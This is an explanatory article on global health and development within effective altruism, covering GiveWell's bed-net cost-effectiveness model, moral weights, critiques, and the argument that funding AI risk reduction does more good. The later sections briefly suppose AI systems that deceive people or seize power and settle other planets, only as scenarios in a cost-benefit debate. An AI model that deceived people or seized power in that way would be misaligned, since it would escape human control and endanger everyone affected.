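# Global health and development as an effective altruism cause, and its competition with AI risk

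## What effective altruists mean by global health and development

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement of people who use evidence and reasoning to find out what helps others most, then give money or choose careers accordingly. It grew out of several small communities in the late 2000s and took its name in 2011. Global health and development (GHD) is the part of the movement that funds health and anti-poverty programmes in poor countries. It was the movement's best-known cause for years, and it is the usual comparison when people ask whether effective altruists now spend too much on reducing the risks of artificial intelligence.

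Most of the money funds cheap interventions delivered to large numbers of people. The Against Malaria Foundation distributes insecticide-treated mosquito nets. Malaria Consortium hands out antimalarial drugs during peak malaria season. Other charities give young children vitamin A, encourage parents to bring infants in for routine vaccination, or add chlorine to drinking water. GiveDirectly transfers cash to poor households and lets them decide what to do with it.

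The people who benefit are alive now, they live in poor countries, and somebody can usually count the gain, in deaths averted or income raised. Effective altruists tend to sort causes in this way, by who benefits. According to the Forum essay *Why do effective altruists support the causes we do*, the main dividing lines run between present humans, non-human animals and future conscious beings. GHD takes the present humans and narrows them to the poorest, mainly because of price. EA Forum's *Global health & development*, a topic entry on the movement's main discussion site, has the standard comparison. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, puts the cost of saving a child's life with nets at about $5,500, while Britain's National Health Service will consider £25,000 to £37,000 a fair price for one year of healthy life. (How GiveWell reaches such a figure is a long story, and the next section tells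 it.)

Measurability is the least strictly applied of these features. In mid-2020 EA Funds' Global Health and Development Fund, a pooled fund for small donors, covered work ranging from direct healthcare to helping governments design policy. Its manager had granted $1.7 million to Malaria Consortium in March 2019 and, a month later, $60,000 to Instiglio, which designs contracts that pay health programmes by results. The lives saved by designing a contract can't be counted directly, as nets can.

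### Choosing a cause area

Effective altruists divide money and careers among cause areas, which are broad problems such as global health, farm-animal welfare and AI risk. Most charities, by contrast, begin with one cause and stay in it. Giving What We Can's *Introducing Effective Altruism Funds* (2017) breaks a donor's decision into four questions: which problems matter most, which interventions make progress on them, which charities carry out those interventions best, and which of those charities have a funding gap that nobody else will fill. Donors' values differ most on the first question, so the funds' designers left it to the donor and gave the other three to an expert.

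To compare problems, effective altruists ask about importance (how many are affected, and how badly), neglectedness (how little others already spend) and tractability (how much progress extra money would buy). These can look like a checklist, but they are better read as factors in a product:

> good done per extra dollar = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% more resources) × (% more resources per extra dollar)

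The first bracket is importance, the next is tractability and the last is neglectedness. The intermediate units cancel when the brackets are multiplied, so a small, neglected problem can rank above a huge, well-funded one. An extra $10 million increases spending by 10% in a field that already spends $100 million, but by about 0.006% in one that spends $160 billion.

Giving What We Can's *Global health and development* reports roughly that larger figure for the grants and loans that wealthy countries give each year, so the organisation concedes that GHD is less neglected than its other high-priority causes. This matters less than it seems to, because a bed net distribution in a particular district can lack a funder even when the field as a whole is well-funded, and a donor's extra dollar goes to that district. How neglected GHD looks depends a good deal on how broadly one defines the problem.

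Organizations also define tractability differently, and some of the later disagreement over priorities reflects this. Giving What We Can explained it in 2017 as having good evidence of what works best, which favors mosquito nets. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in effective altruism, asks how likely it is that a philanthropist can contribute to significant progress. That standard allows for work that no trial has tested, including most work on AI.

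### Where the borders run

GHD is smaller and more selective than foreign aid. Governments give aid for many reasons, including diplomacy, and spread it over roads, schools, refugees and much else. GHD donors look for the few programmes that do the most good per dollar and fund only those. The two overlap because some GHD grants are meant to influence government spending. The EA Funds manager, for instance, supported a J-PAL initiative that helps governments adopt policies backed by evidence. J-PAL is a network of researchers who run trials of anti-poverty programmes.

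People also confuse GHD with global health and wellbeing (GHW), Coefficient Giving's name for a wider portfolio. GHW includes GHD along with other work that the funder judges by its benefits to those alive now or soon, such as scientific research and campaigns against factory farming. A grant to get hens out of cages, for example, is GHW but not GHD.

"Neartermism" is the counterpart of longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Longtermists' top priority is often AI risk, the risk that advanced AI causes a catastrophe, up to human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Neartermists favour causes that help people or animals alive now or soon. Many people given this label dislike it. The EA Forum's topic page for the wider portfolio, *Global health and wellbeing*, lists an April 2022 post in which David Reinstein asks whether everyone could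 agree on a better term.

They have a point, since the word implies a motive that people often don't have. A donor may choose bed nets because trials support them and have no view about future generations, or may even choose them for the sake of the future. In *Four focus areas of effective altruism*, an essay of July 2013, Luke Muehlhauser reported that Holden Karnofsky and Paul Christiano, among others, had argued that even if nearly all value lies in the far future, reducing poverty now may be a surer way to realise it than more direct efforts. Conversely, someone who expects an AI catastrophe within twenty years can fear it on behalf of people already born.

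Two awkward cases show how these categories behave in practice.

EA Forum's definition of GHD explicitly includes economic growth, so it covers projects such as paying economists to advise a low-income country on building up export industries. These projects don't fit the field's preference for programmes that economists can test in randomised trials, because nobody can assign trade policies to countries at random and compare the results. Effective altruists have argued about this preference for years. *Intro to global health and development* (Lizka, 2022), a reading list for newcomers to the Forum, included a critique of it called "Growth and the case against randomista development". In a March 2026 Forum discussion, *Why do EAs focus on global health over global development?*, Evan LaForge granted that the movement too often prefers measurable outcomes to systemic change, but added that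 health work can leave better health systems behind it. Growth policy is best counted as part of GHD, although most GHD donors do not fund it. Coefficient Giving keeps a separate fund for it.

Whether medical research counts as GHD should depend on where the patients live rather than on the laboratory's location. In 2018 the funder, then named Open Philanthropy, awarded $11.3 million to the Institute for Protein Design at the University of Washington in Seattle, in part to look for a universal flu vaccine. Flu patients live everywhere, so this is GHW at most, and because such a vaccine might make a pandemic less severe, it also overlaps with the funders' category of global catastrophic risk. If the same laboratory worked on a malaria vaccine, nearly all the patients would be poor, and it would seem perverse to leave the project out of GHD because the scientists are paid in Seattle.

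### Singer's pond and the organisations that followed

The moral argument behind GHD is older than the movement. Peter Singer, an Australian philosopher, published "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" in 1972, with refugees from East Bengal in mind. The argument is short:

1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad.
2. If we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it.
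3. By giving to relief organisations, people in rich countries can prevent such suffering and death at the cost of things that matter far less.
4. So they ought to give, and they do wrong if they spend the money on luxuries instead.

The drowning child example supports step 2. A man walking past a shallow pond sees a child drowning. Wading in will ruin his clothes, but everyone agrees that he must do it. Singer argues that the apparent differences between the pond and a famine don't matter morally. In his view, the duty to help is the same whether the child is ten yards or ten thousand miles away. It also remains when other people could help, since a crowd of idle bystanders would not excuse the man at the pond.

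Critics have objected to step 2. Read strictly, it obliges people to keep giving until another gift would mean sacrificing something as important as what it prevents. Singer also offered a milder version, on which people need only give up what has no moral significance, but even that would rule out most shopping. Kwame Anthony Appiah raised a different concern in 2006. If all that counts is preventing the most harm, perhaps the man should keep his expensive suit dry, sell it and give the proceeds to charity. Appiah thought the man should save the child in front of him. William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, was more willing to accept the logic. Asked in 2015 about a burning building with a child and a Picasso inside, he said the effective altruist should rescue the painting and sell it for charity. He later endorsed a definition on which people do the most good they can without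 violating constraints such as duties to those nearby.

This exchange shows how effective altruism differs from Singer's position. Singer argued that people must help, and effective altruists added that they should look for the help that achieves most. That addition makes step 3 the hard part of the argument, though it seems like a formality in the 1972 paper. Step 3 is an empirical claim about what relief organisations achieve, and a donor can accept the whole argument without knowing which organisation to give to.

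Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld belonged to an informal group of colleagues in finance who were trying to pick good charities but could not find the data they needed. In 2007, with money from other members, the two founded GiveWell to do the research full time. Ian Turner pointed out in a July 2026 comment on the Forum thread *Has Global Health Been Rigorously Compared With Other Cause Areas?* that GiveWell first planned to evaluate many causes, including economic opportunity. Its focus on poor countries and global health came later.

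Giving What We Can began among philosophers at Oxford. MacAskill says a chance meeting with Ord in 2009 drew him away from the philosophy of language. That November, the two of them and Bernadette Young launched the organisation around a pledge to give at least a tenth of one's income, for life, to whichever organisations can best use it to improve the lives of others. This is much more than most people give, though still far short of what Singer's principle seems to demand.

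Large-scale funding came through Good Ventures, the foundation that Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, started in 2011. Singer's writing had influenced them too. Good Ventures and GiveWell worked on a joint project, initially called GiveWell Labs, to look for giving opportunities beyond GiveWell's recommended charities. They renamed it the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014, and it began to operate independently in 2017. It became Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It is the movement's biggest funder of work on AI risk, although it began inside GiveWell, a charity evaluator now known for supporting mosquito net distribution.

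### From "global poverty" to "global health and development"

Effective altruists early on called this cause "poverty". *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists*, by Hurford, Reese and colleagues, listed "Poverty" among the causes respondents could say they supported. The name "Global Health and Development" was in use by February 2017, when the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Introducing the EA Funds* (2017) gave it to one of the funds. The Centre revised that page in 2018, so the original wording may have differed, though an early tally of donations to the funds uses the same name. At the time, Giving What We Can, then part of the Centre, called the fund the "Global Development Fund". Three years later, the fund's own page still used both names.

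Nobody seems to have announced the change of name, and it has no exact date. Rethink Priorities, which ran later editions of the survey, still offered "Global Poverty" as an option in 2019, and by 2024 was writing "global health and poverty". An undated reference entry titled *Global poverty* has nearly the same text as the EA Forum's entry on global health and development, except that it gives the cost of saving a life with nets as $3,500. That figure dates from 2016, but the reading list includes a work from 2020, so someone was still updating the entry under the old title well after the new one had caught on. The Forum now treats poverty as a narrower topic, and its own *Global poverty* entry, last edited in July 2022, covers only the lack of income and possessions to meet basic needs.

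The newer label is more accurate, which may be why it prevailed. Nets and malaria drugs mainly keep children alive rather than make people richer.

### Existential risk in the early movement

A common short history has effective altruists starting with poverty and later moving on to AI. It is about half right.

In *Some Early History of Effective Altruism*, Anthis traces the movement to separate groups that gradually merged: GiveWell and Good Ventures, the Oxford organisations, and Felicifia, a utilitarian discussion forum opened in 2008. Another strand came from people already worried about human extinction, who gathered around the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), which studied AI safety; Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute; and LessWrong, a forum about rational thinking. Muehlhauser's 2013 list of the movement's focus areas, published two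 years after the movement got its name, already included the far future as well as poverty reduction.

In the 2014 survey, 579 of 813 self-described effective altruists supported poverty as a cause and 332 supported work on AI risk. Respondents could choose several causes, and 441 chose at least one of AI, other existential risks and the far future. More respondents had first heard of effective altruism through LessWrong (255) than through GiveWell and Giving What We Can together (121).

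These figures probably overstate the share of effective altruists focused on extinction risk. Hurford and colleagues warned that they had shared the survey on LessWrong but not on the websites of GiveWell or Giving What We Can. Even so, poverty ranked clearly ahead of AI, and the gap was wider in reported giving, with 211 respondents saying they had donated to the Against Malaria Foundation and 77 to MIRI.

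## How GiveWell measures the good a donation does

GiveWell estimates how many children a mosquito net campaign has saved by multiplying several quantities together. Some of these come from trials and surveys, and others are judgement calls. GiveWell can't count the lives saved directly, because nobody knows which of the children under the nets would otherwise have died.

### From a net to a death averted

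In January 2026 GiveWell approved $62.6 million for Malaria Consortium to distribute nets in four Nigerian states, the largest award in GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025*. Malaria Consortium plans to hand out more than 16 million nets and cover more than 27 million people, according to its *Insecticide-treated net distribution campaign and evaluation in Nigeria*. The grant comes to less than $4 a net, or about $2.30 a person.

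Malaria mostly kills young children, so GiveWell next converts the price of a net into the cost of protecting a child under five. GiveWell's *Mass Distribution of Insecticide-Treated Nets (ITNs)* (2023) uses Uganda as its worked example. People there use 63% of the nets, about 1.8 people sleep under each net in use, and 17% of the population is under five. At those rates, 100 nets protect about 19 young children, and at $3.91 a net, protecting each child costs about $20. GiveWell had calculated almost the same figure, $20.20, for a December 2024 grant covering four other Nigerian states. The remaining inputs come from that earlier grant, which GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* describes in full.

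> cost per child death averted = C ÷ [(1 − a) × y × m × e]

| Input | Best guess | GiveWell's middle range | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| C: cost per young child reached | $20.20 | $15.15–$25.25 | Budgets and surveys, plus a guess about net use |
| a: share who would have slept under a net anyway | 22% | 14–30% | An estimate for another country, adjusted with survey data |
| y: years of protection | 1.2 | 0.8–1.5 | Field studies of wear, plus a judgement about when the next campaign would have come |
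| m: yearly death rate from malaria without nets | 0.68% | 0.34–1.02% | Disease models and surveys, plus an allowance for indirect deaths |
| e: share of those deaths that nets prevent | 55% | 44–66% | Randomised trials, with adjustments |

A million dollars spent on nets reaches about 49,500 young children, of whom about 38,500 would not otherwise have slept under one. Without nets, malaria would kill roughly 310 of those children over 1.2 years. Nets prevent 55% of these deaths, or about 170, so averting one child's death costs $5,875 based on GiveWell's unrounded figures.

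The effect of nets is the input with the strongest evidence. A 2018 Cochrane review by Pryce and colleagues pooled 23 studies and found that nets cut malaria cases by 45% and child deaths from all causes by 17%. GiveWell starts from the reduction in cases and in effect assumes that malaria deaths fall by the same proportion. Only about 70% of people in the trials used their nets, so the benefit to those who did should be larger than the average. GiveWell estimates a 68% reduction for a child with full, effective coverage. Adjustments, including one for mosquitoes' resistance to insecticide, lower the figure for Nigeria to 55%.

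GiveWell's Nigerian inputs imply about 3.7 deaths averted for every 1,000 children protected for a year. A Cochrane estimate cited by Giving What We Can, 5.53, provides a rough check. GiveWell's lower number makes sense because child mortality has fallen a long way since the trials behind the Cochrane estimate.

The death rate without nets is much less certain than the trial result, and it affects the cost estimate more. Records of why children die are unreliable where malaria is worst, so GiveWell combines estimates from global disease models, then adds deaths that malaria causes indirectly by weakening children against other illnesses. Varying this rate across its middle range moves the cost per child death averted from about $3,900 to about $11,600, while doing the same with the trial result moves it only from $4,800 to $7,200. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026), which covers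 a newer grant in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC), puts the rate for GiveWell's recent Nigerian campaigns at 0.73%, which would lower the cost slightly.

Nets also wear out, and some never go up. In the DRC, more than 80% of infants slept under a net just after a campaign, about 50% did so two years later and about 20% after three, according to GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC*. The 63% figure for use is weaker than it looks. GiveWell took the 70% from the trials and knocked a tenth off as a best guess. GiveWell (2026) was still using the number in May, while paying researchers to find out why people leave nets unhung. (In small pilots, some communities in Nigeria and Uganda preferred soft, coloured nets to white ones.)

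Two of these inputs fit the 2026 campaign badly, but they push the result in opposite directions. Dividing a grant by the number of nets can miss money from other sources and nets that disappear on the way. For an earlier Malaria Consortium campaign in Ondo state, this division gives $3.60 a net, but GiveWell's *Malaria Consortium* (2025) puts the full cost at $5.59. The 1.2-year figure is for states where the money only brings a campaign forward. GiveWell used 1.8 years for Ondo because the state would probably have had no campaign at all without the money, and the four states in the 2026 grant had also gone years without one. Putting both Ondo figures into the formula gives about $5,500, so the two errors nearly cancel.

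In the last step, GiveWell asks what other funders would have done. It took 15% off its Nigerian estimate because the Global Fund or the US government might have paid for some of the nets. The discount was far larger for a grant in the DRC, which buys 92 million nets. GiveWell counts only 46 million of them as additional, because the Global Fund would otherwise have bought nets with money that it will now spend on delivery. GiveWell calls some of its inputs on the value of other funders' spending "guesstimates". These discounts raise the estimated cost per life saved, while counting the older children and adults whom nets also save lowers it. The final Nigerian estimate is about $4,300 per life saved.

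GiveWell has begun to check such forecasts against what happened. Its researchers compared DRC households on either side of provincial borders, where one side had recently received nets and the other had not. GiveWell says the campaigns reduced infections and child deaths by roughly as much as it had predicted. GiveWell was evaluating its own forecasts, and it was still reviewing an outside researcher's replication when it published the result, but this is better evidence than most charities have.

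### Putting deaths and income on one scale

To compare nets with cash, a donor has to decide how much extra income is as valuable as saving a life. GiveWell does this with moral weights, which use the value of doubling one person's consumption for a year as their unit. Averting the death of a child under five from malaria counts as 116 units, and averting the death of someone older counts as 73.

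These weights can't be measured in a trial. GiveDirectly, which GiveWell has evaluated for years, describes them as subjective judgements from staff, donors and beneficiaries. The beneficiaries' views came from a 2019 survey of poor people in Kenya and Ghana by the research firm IDinsight. GiveWell publishes a tool that lets readers substitute their own weights.

GiveWell's benchmark is the good done by giving cash to someone who lives on $2.15 a day, counting only the extra consumption. Producing one unit of good this way costs roughly $300. Spending $5,875 on mosquito nets produces 116 units, at about $51 each, so nets do about six times as much good per dollar, which GiveWell writes as "6x".

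GiveWell's published figure for the Nigerian grant is 15x. The 6x figure counts only deaths averted among young children, which make up half of the modelled benefits. Deaths averted among older people account for another 20% and higher incomes in later life for 30%, and including them raises the figure to about 12x. GiveWell then adjusts upwards for benefits outside the main model and downwards for other funders, which brings the total to 15x. The income gains rest on two studies of historical campaigns to eradicate malaria, which GiveWell discounts by 70%. It has admitted to being "nervous" that so much depends on them. A donor who gave a young child's life half GiveWell's moral weight would get about 11x.

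Nets rated at 15x are about four or five times as good as GiveDirectly's transfers. A 15x rating used to mean fifteen times as good, but new research persuaded GiveWell that GiveDirectly's main programme does three to four times as much good as it had thought. In November 2025, GiveWell redefined the benchmark in terms of consumption alone, which kept the old value and left existing scores comparable. GiveWell had been out by a factor of three on one of the programmes it knew best, so small differences between multiples mean very little. It calls its estimates "extremely rough" and relies on other factors, such as a charity's track record, when two are close.

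### Funding bars and the next dollar

A funding bar is the lowest cost-effectiveness at which a funder will still make a grant. GiveWell sets its bar at the level where it expects to have enough money for every grant above the bar, so the bar falls as donations grow. In 2026 GiveWell lowered the bar from 8x to 6x, which it expects to allow around $90 million of grants it might not otherwise have made.

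GiveWell's 2025 grants averaged about 16x, twice the bar at the time. A donor can't expect the next dollar to do as well, because a funder who ranks opportunities properly has already funded the best ones. The remaining opportunities are in places with less malaria, or are campaigns that other funders might have covered anyway. The bar is therefore a better guide than the average for someone deciding what to do with a new donation. If the extra $90 million averages 7x, it still does as much good as about $39 million at 16x.

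Coefficient Giving sets a cost-effectiveness bar for its whole global health and wellbeing portfolio, expressed as a multiple of the good done by giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. In July 2026 it lowered this bar from about 2,000x to about 1,000x, which means a health grant must add a year of healthy life for every $100 spent. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) equates the new bar with roughly 4.5x in GiveWell's units, somewhat below GiveWell's own bar.

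The exchange rate between the two scales is a judgement. Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025) explains that researchers from both organisations scored a sample of each other's grants. Their scores differed by about 11% on GiveWell's grants but by a factor of roughly three on Coefficient Giving's, many of which pay for policy work or research that may well fail. Coefficient Giving gave both sides equal weight and settled on what it calls a "fudge factor" of 1.6. A gap between 4.5x and 6x is well within the error of that procedure.

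### The 2025 results

GiveWell directed $427 million in the year to January 2026 and expects the programmes it funded to save about 86,000 lives. That is a crude average of about $5,000 a life, close to the figures for nets.

The 86,000 lives come only from grants meant mainly to reduce deaths, while the $427 million also includes other grants, such as those for iron supplements to treat anaemia and projects to raise incomes. About $39 million went on grants meant mainly to improve GiveWell's information. Leaving such grants out would lower the cost per life. However, the 86,000 is a forecast from models like the one above, not a count of lives saved. Some of the grants run for several years or depend on conditions that may not be met. The $5,000 figure is also an average, so the effect of the next $5,000 donated may differ.

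### Objections

Deworming is the best-known case of GiveWell backing a programme on disputed evidence. In a Kenyan trial, Edward Miguel and Michael Kremer found that treating schoolchildren for intestinal worms improved attendance, and a follow-up twenty years later found that those treated for longer earned about 13% more an hour. But a 2015 reanalysis found errors in the original study. Cochrane reviewers who pooled many trials also found little or no effect on children's weight, blood or school results, and it is hard to see how the pills could raise adult earnings if they barely change children's health.

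GiveWell counted only about an eighth of the measured 13% income gain, but treatment costs so little that this was enough for deworming to meet its cost-effectiveness threshold. Funding deworming is a reasonable bet if that discount is about right, though no experiment can show whether an eighth is better than a fiftieth. In 2022 GiveWell removed the deworming charities from its top list, which it now reserves for programmes with a high likelihood of strong impact. Those charities received about $1.4 million in 2025, a third of one per cent of the total. The dispute matters beyond deworming because GiveWell has used the deworming evidence to cross-check the income gains it credits to nets.

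Angus Deaton, who won the 2015 Nobel prize in economics, argues that when foreigners pay for services, governments have less need to tax their citizens and so less need to answer to them. The philosopher Leif Wenar argued in "The Deaths of Effective Altruism" (2024) that GiveWell advertises the lives it saves but gives far less prominence to the harms of aid.

Some details on GiveWell's own grant pages support these critics. When GiveWell funded nets in Ondo, it had not investigated exactly why the state was paying nothing towards the campaign. In the DRC, it expects to provide about two thirds of the money for nets in 2027–2029, and it lists the risks that other funders may withdraw and that extra campaigns may overburden the national malaria programme. It does count government staff time as a cost of distributing nets, at $0.15 to $0.35 a net, but it extrapolated that figure from a single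 distribution in Malawi in 2012.

But the political harms would have to be large to change the conclusion. Governments run these campaigns through their own malaria programmes, and taking away the nets would not in itself make a state more accountable, at least not before the children concerned had grown up or died. Deaton himself credits outside help with saving millions of lives through vaccination and disease control. Nobody has measured the political damage well or shown that it is large enough to cancel a 15x estimate, though the objection becomes stronger as GiveWell becomes the main funder of a country's malaria prevention.

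John Halstead and Hauke Hillebrandt made a different criticism in "Growth and the case against randomista development" (2020). They argued that economic growth has done far more for the poor than any programme tested in a trial, and that donors should therefore pay for research and advice that might bring growth about. This is tempting because the possible benefit is large in GiveWell's units. Suppose a reform makes 100 million people 1% richer for ten years. A 1% rise is worth about a seventieth of a doubling, so the reform produces about 14 million units, equal to about $270 million of grants at 16x. A $10 million advisory project would match GiveWell's average if it raised the chance of such a reform by four percentage points, and would match the 6x bar if it raised it by less than two.

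Sceptics answer that economists disagree about what causes growth, and that governments rarely reform because a foreign donor paid for a report. When they do reform, it is very hard to tell whether the advice made any difference, so a growth donor learns little from success or failure. Coefficient Giving accepts that risk with its growth fund, while GiveWell mostly does not. The two could agree on every number in the example except the four percentage points, which no trial can measure.

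## The argument that reducing AI risk does more good

The case for AI risk also depends on a probability that no trial can measure, namely how far a given sum of money lowers the chance of a catastrophe. The difference from the growth example is how much is at stake. Two Oxford philosophers, Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, argue that in the most important decisions people face today, effects more than about a century away matter most. Applied to AI, the argument goes like this:

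1. Future people count as much as people alive now.
2. There may be vastly many of them.
3. Advanced AI could end that future or make it permanently worse.
4. Money spent now can lower the chance of this.
5. Under uncertainty, we should choose the option with the highest expected value. (To find it, multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results.)
6. So money spent on reducing AI risk does more good than money spent on global health.

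### Mosquito nets against AI safety

The conclusion follows only if the expected benefit of AI safety spending is large enough, so Greaves and MacAskill compare it with the benefit of buying antimalarial nets. GiveWell estimated at the time that nets saved a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. For AI, Greaves and MacAskill assume that the chance of a catastrophe this century is at least 0.1%, and that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would cut that chance by a hundredth. This would lower the risk by at least 0.001 percentage points, or one in 100,000. The benefit then depends on how many people will live in the future.

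| Expected future people | One way to reach that number | Value of $100 on AI safety, in lives | Multiple of nets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 trillion | A million years on Earth, with 10 billion lives a century | 100 | 4,000 |
| A billion billion | A one-in-a-billion chance of settling the Solar System | 1 million | 40 million |
| A trillion trillion | A small chance of settling the galaxy | 1 trillion | 40 trillion |

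Greaves and MacAskill consider the last row the reasonable minimum, but the first row is more persuasive. It doesn't depend on space travel or conscious software, and AI safety still does thousands of times more good.

No trial supports the AI figures, and Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that there is no hard quantitative evidence on how cost-effective AI safety work is. They set the 0.1% below the 1–10% that experts tend to give, and the 1% is their own estimate. If donors spent $1 billion and no catastrophe followed, nobody could tell whether the money had made the difference. GiveWell's model also has weak inputs, but researchers can at least count infections afterward.

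### Counting only people alive today

A donor who gives no weight to future generations counts only the 8.2 billion people now alive. At roughly $5,000 a life, $1 billion given to GiveWell's programmes saves 200,000 of them, or 0.0024%. Spending $1 billion on AI risk therefore saves as many lives in expectation if it cuts the chance of extinction by about 0.0024 percentage points. That is about 1/4,100 of the total risk for someone who puts it at 10%, as Toby Ord does for the next century, and 1/41 for someone who puts it at 0.1%.

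GiveWell's beneficiaries are mostly young children, which raises the break-even threshold. Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, estimated that the average person would lose 32.5 years of life if everyone died tomorrow, and a small child loses about twice that. Counting years instead of lives would move the threshold towards 0.005 points. GiveWell's moral weights, which favour children less strongly, would put it nearer 0.004.

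Several people have tried to estimate what the money would buy. Lewis assumed a 1% risk of extinction over the century and a project that costs $1 billion a year and reduces that risk by a hundredth. On average, the project would add one year of life per $9,200, compared with the $100 per healthy year that Coefficient Giving now requires of its health grants. He concluded that reducing extinction risk was a good buy by the standards of rich countries' health services but probably not the best one available.

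The forecaster Eli Lifland made a more optimistic estimate in *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*. He combined Ord's 10% estimate of AI risk with an old estimate by the careers charity 80,000 Hours that an extra $100 million a year would cut that risk by 1%. Assuming the spending lasts 30 years, he calculated a cost of $375 per life saved, about a twelfth of the GiveWell figure he used.

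In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley consider a $400 billion package of American measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They think it would cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points over a decade, and more likely by 0.5.

Here are the estimates in common units, using Lewis's central inputs, which give a lower cost than his average.

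| Estimate | Cut in risk per $1 billion, in percentage points | Cost per present life saved |
|---|---|---|
| Lewis | 0.0001 | about $120,000 |
| Shulman and Thornley | 0.00025 to 0.00125 | $80,000 to $16,000 |
| Greaves and MacAskill | 0.001 | about $12,000 |
| Break-even with GiveWell | 0.0024 | $5,000 |
| Lifland | 0.033 | about $375 |

The estimates differ by a factor of more than 300, and the break-even point falls within that range. They also measure different things. Only Lifland's estimate and Greaves and MacAskill's are specific to AI, and Greaves and MacAskill's is deliberately low. Most of the money in Shulman and Thornley's package goes to pandemics, so its average is weak evidence about AI.

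Lifland called the two causes roughly equal on this basis, meaning within a factor of ten to a hundred. One commenter on his essay guessed that returns would fall ten- to a hundredfold after the first billion dollars, which would raise the $375 figure to between $3,750 and $37,500. Another pointed out that many people alive today will die of other causes before a catastrophe late in the century. On present evidence, a donor who cares only about people alive now could reasonably choose either cause.

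US government agencies will spend $7 million or more to save one American life, about 1,400 times GiveWell's cost per life saved. By that standard, Shulman and Thornley value their package at $646 billion or more, or about $517 billion if they count only Americans alive today. This is a good argument for public spending on AI safety, but it doesn't give private donors a reason to prefer AI safety to nets.

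### Whether future people count

The longtermist version of the argument depends on counting it as a loss if future people never exist. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, and people who are never born lose nothing. Extinction is therefore bad for the people it kills, but not for the trillions who would have followed.

Greaves and MacAskill reply that extinction is not the only risk from AI. An AI that seized power might settle other planets, or a dictator might use AI to enforce an ideology forever. Someone lives in those futures either way, so improving them is good even on most person-affecting views. This reply works well for the dictatorship case. In the takeover case, though, nearly all the inhabitants might be AIs, so the reply also has to assume that AIs' lives can go well or badly. For a donor who doubts this, the reply gives much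 weaker support for reducing AI risk.

The argument also assumes that a benefit counts for no less because it comes later. Most moral philosophers agree, but with a discount of 1% a year, the 100 trillion future lives in the first table count as only about 10 billion, and AI safety does less than half as much good as nets.

### If the danger never passes

A long future requires humanity to survive every century on the way. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that people who think extinction is likely should therefore put less value on preventing it. Suppose that each century of human life is worth v and carries the same risk of extinction, r. A project that removes a fraction f of this century's risk raises the chance of surviving it by f × r. Survival is worth v ÷ r, because at a steady risk humanity can expect about 1 ÷ r centuries, counting this one. The risk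 cancels out:

> value of the project = (f × r) × (v ÷ r) = f × v

If humanity faces a 20% risk of extinction every century, it can expect to last about five centuries. That amounts to 50 billion lives, using Greaves and MacAskill's figure of 10 billion lives a century. Even removing all of this century's risk would then be worth only one century of human life.

Thorstad's model removes the astronomical numbers, but that alone doesn't make nets the better choice. Its 50 billion people are still six times the number alive today, so the break-even falls to a risk reduction of about 0.0004 percentage points per $1 billion. Greaves and MacAskill's figure for AI is well above that, while Lewis's is below it.

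The usual answer to Thorstad is that we live in a "time of perils", after which the risk will drop. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 16 centuries of human life if the danger lasts two centuries and then falls to 0.1% a century, but only a tenth of a century if the danger lasts fifty centuries. Thorstad finds little reason to expect a short period of danger. He says hopes that humanity will grow wiser are vague. He also objects to an economic model in which richer societies buy more safety, because it treats consumption as the source of the risk, when the worst threats come from technology.

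Thorstad leaves aside the most relevant possibility here, that AI itself ends the danger, for instance by putting civilisation under an authority that can manage every other risk. Someone who expects superintelligent AI either to destroy humanity or to protect it for good already believes in a short time of perils. Thorstad's argument therefore gives them little reason to change their mind about AI, though nobody has good evidence that it would protect us.

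### Whether the money helps

Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-founder, made the best-known early attack on this premise. In 2012 the Singularity Institute was the main charity working on AI risk, and readers kept asking GiveWell to evaluate it. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky declined to recommend it and suspected that its work might make a catastrophe more likely.

The Institute wanted to work out a goal that a superintelligent AI could safely pursue. Karnofsky thought that such a plan had a more than 90% chance of ending badly, even if a hundred brilliant experts had checked it, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way. He preferred AI designed as a tool. Google Maps, for example, ranks routes and shows them to the driver, without pursuing any goal that could lead it to deceive people. He also saw signs that the Institute was badly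 run.

He had already written on GiveWell's blog that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides", and the 2012 essay itself called existential risk a fairly promising area for philanthropy. He later changed his mind about the opportunity for donors, and in 2016 he announced that Open Philanthropy would make AI risk a major priority. Alexander Berger, who used to run the funder's global health work and is now its chief executive, changed his mind more slowly. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), he writes that he at first doubted the work was as important or tractable as his colleagues believed, and that people who expected rapid progress in AI have predicted it better than he did.

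The hope that AI would remain a tool looks much weaker now that companies build systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Karnofsky's worry about untested plans has held up better, because faster progress makes the danger more plausible but isn't evidence that a particular grant reduces it.

AI risk is also less neglected than it was. When Greaves and MacAskill wrote, the largest funder was spending under $30 million a year on it. In 2025 Coefficient Giving gave $157 million to technical AI safety alone, so an additional dollar probably does less good now. A similar worry applies to longtermism in general. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney point out that the standard arguments establish only a minimal version of the view. These arguments fall well short of showing that society should move a large share of its resources to longtermist priorities.

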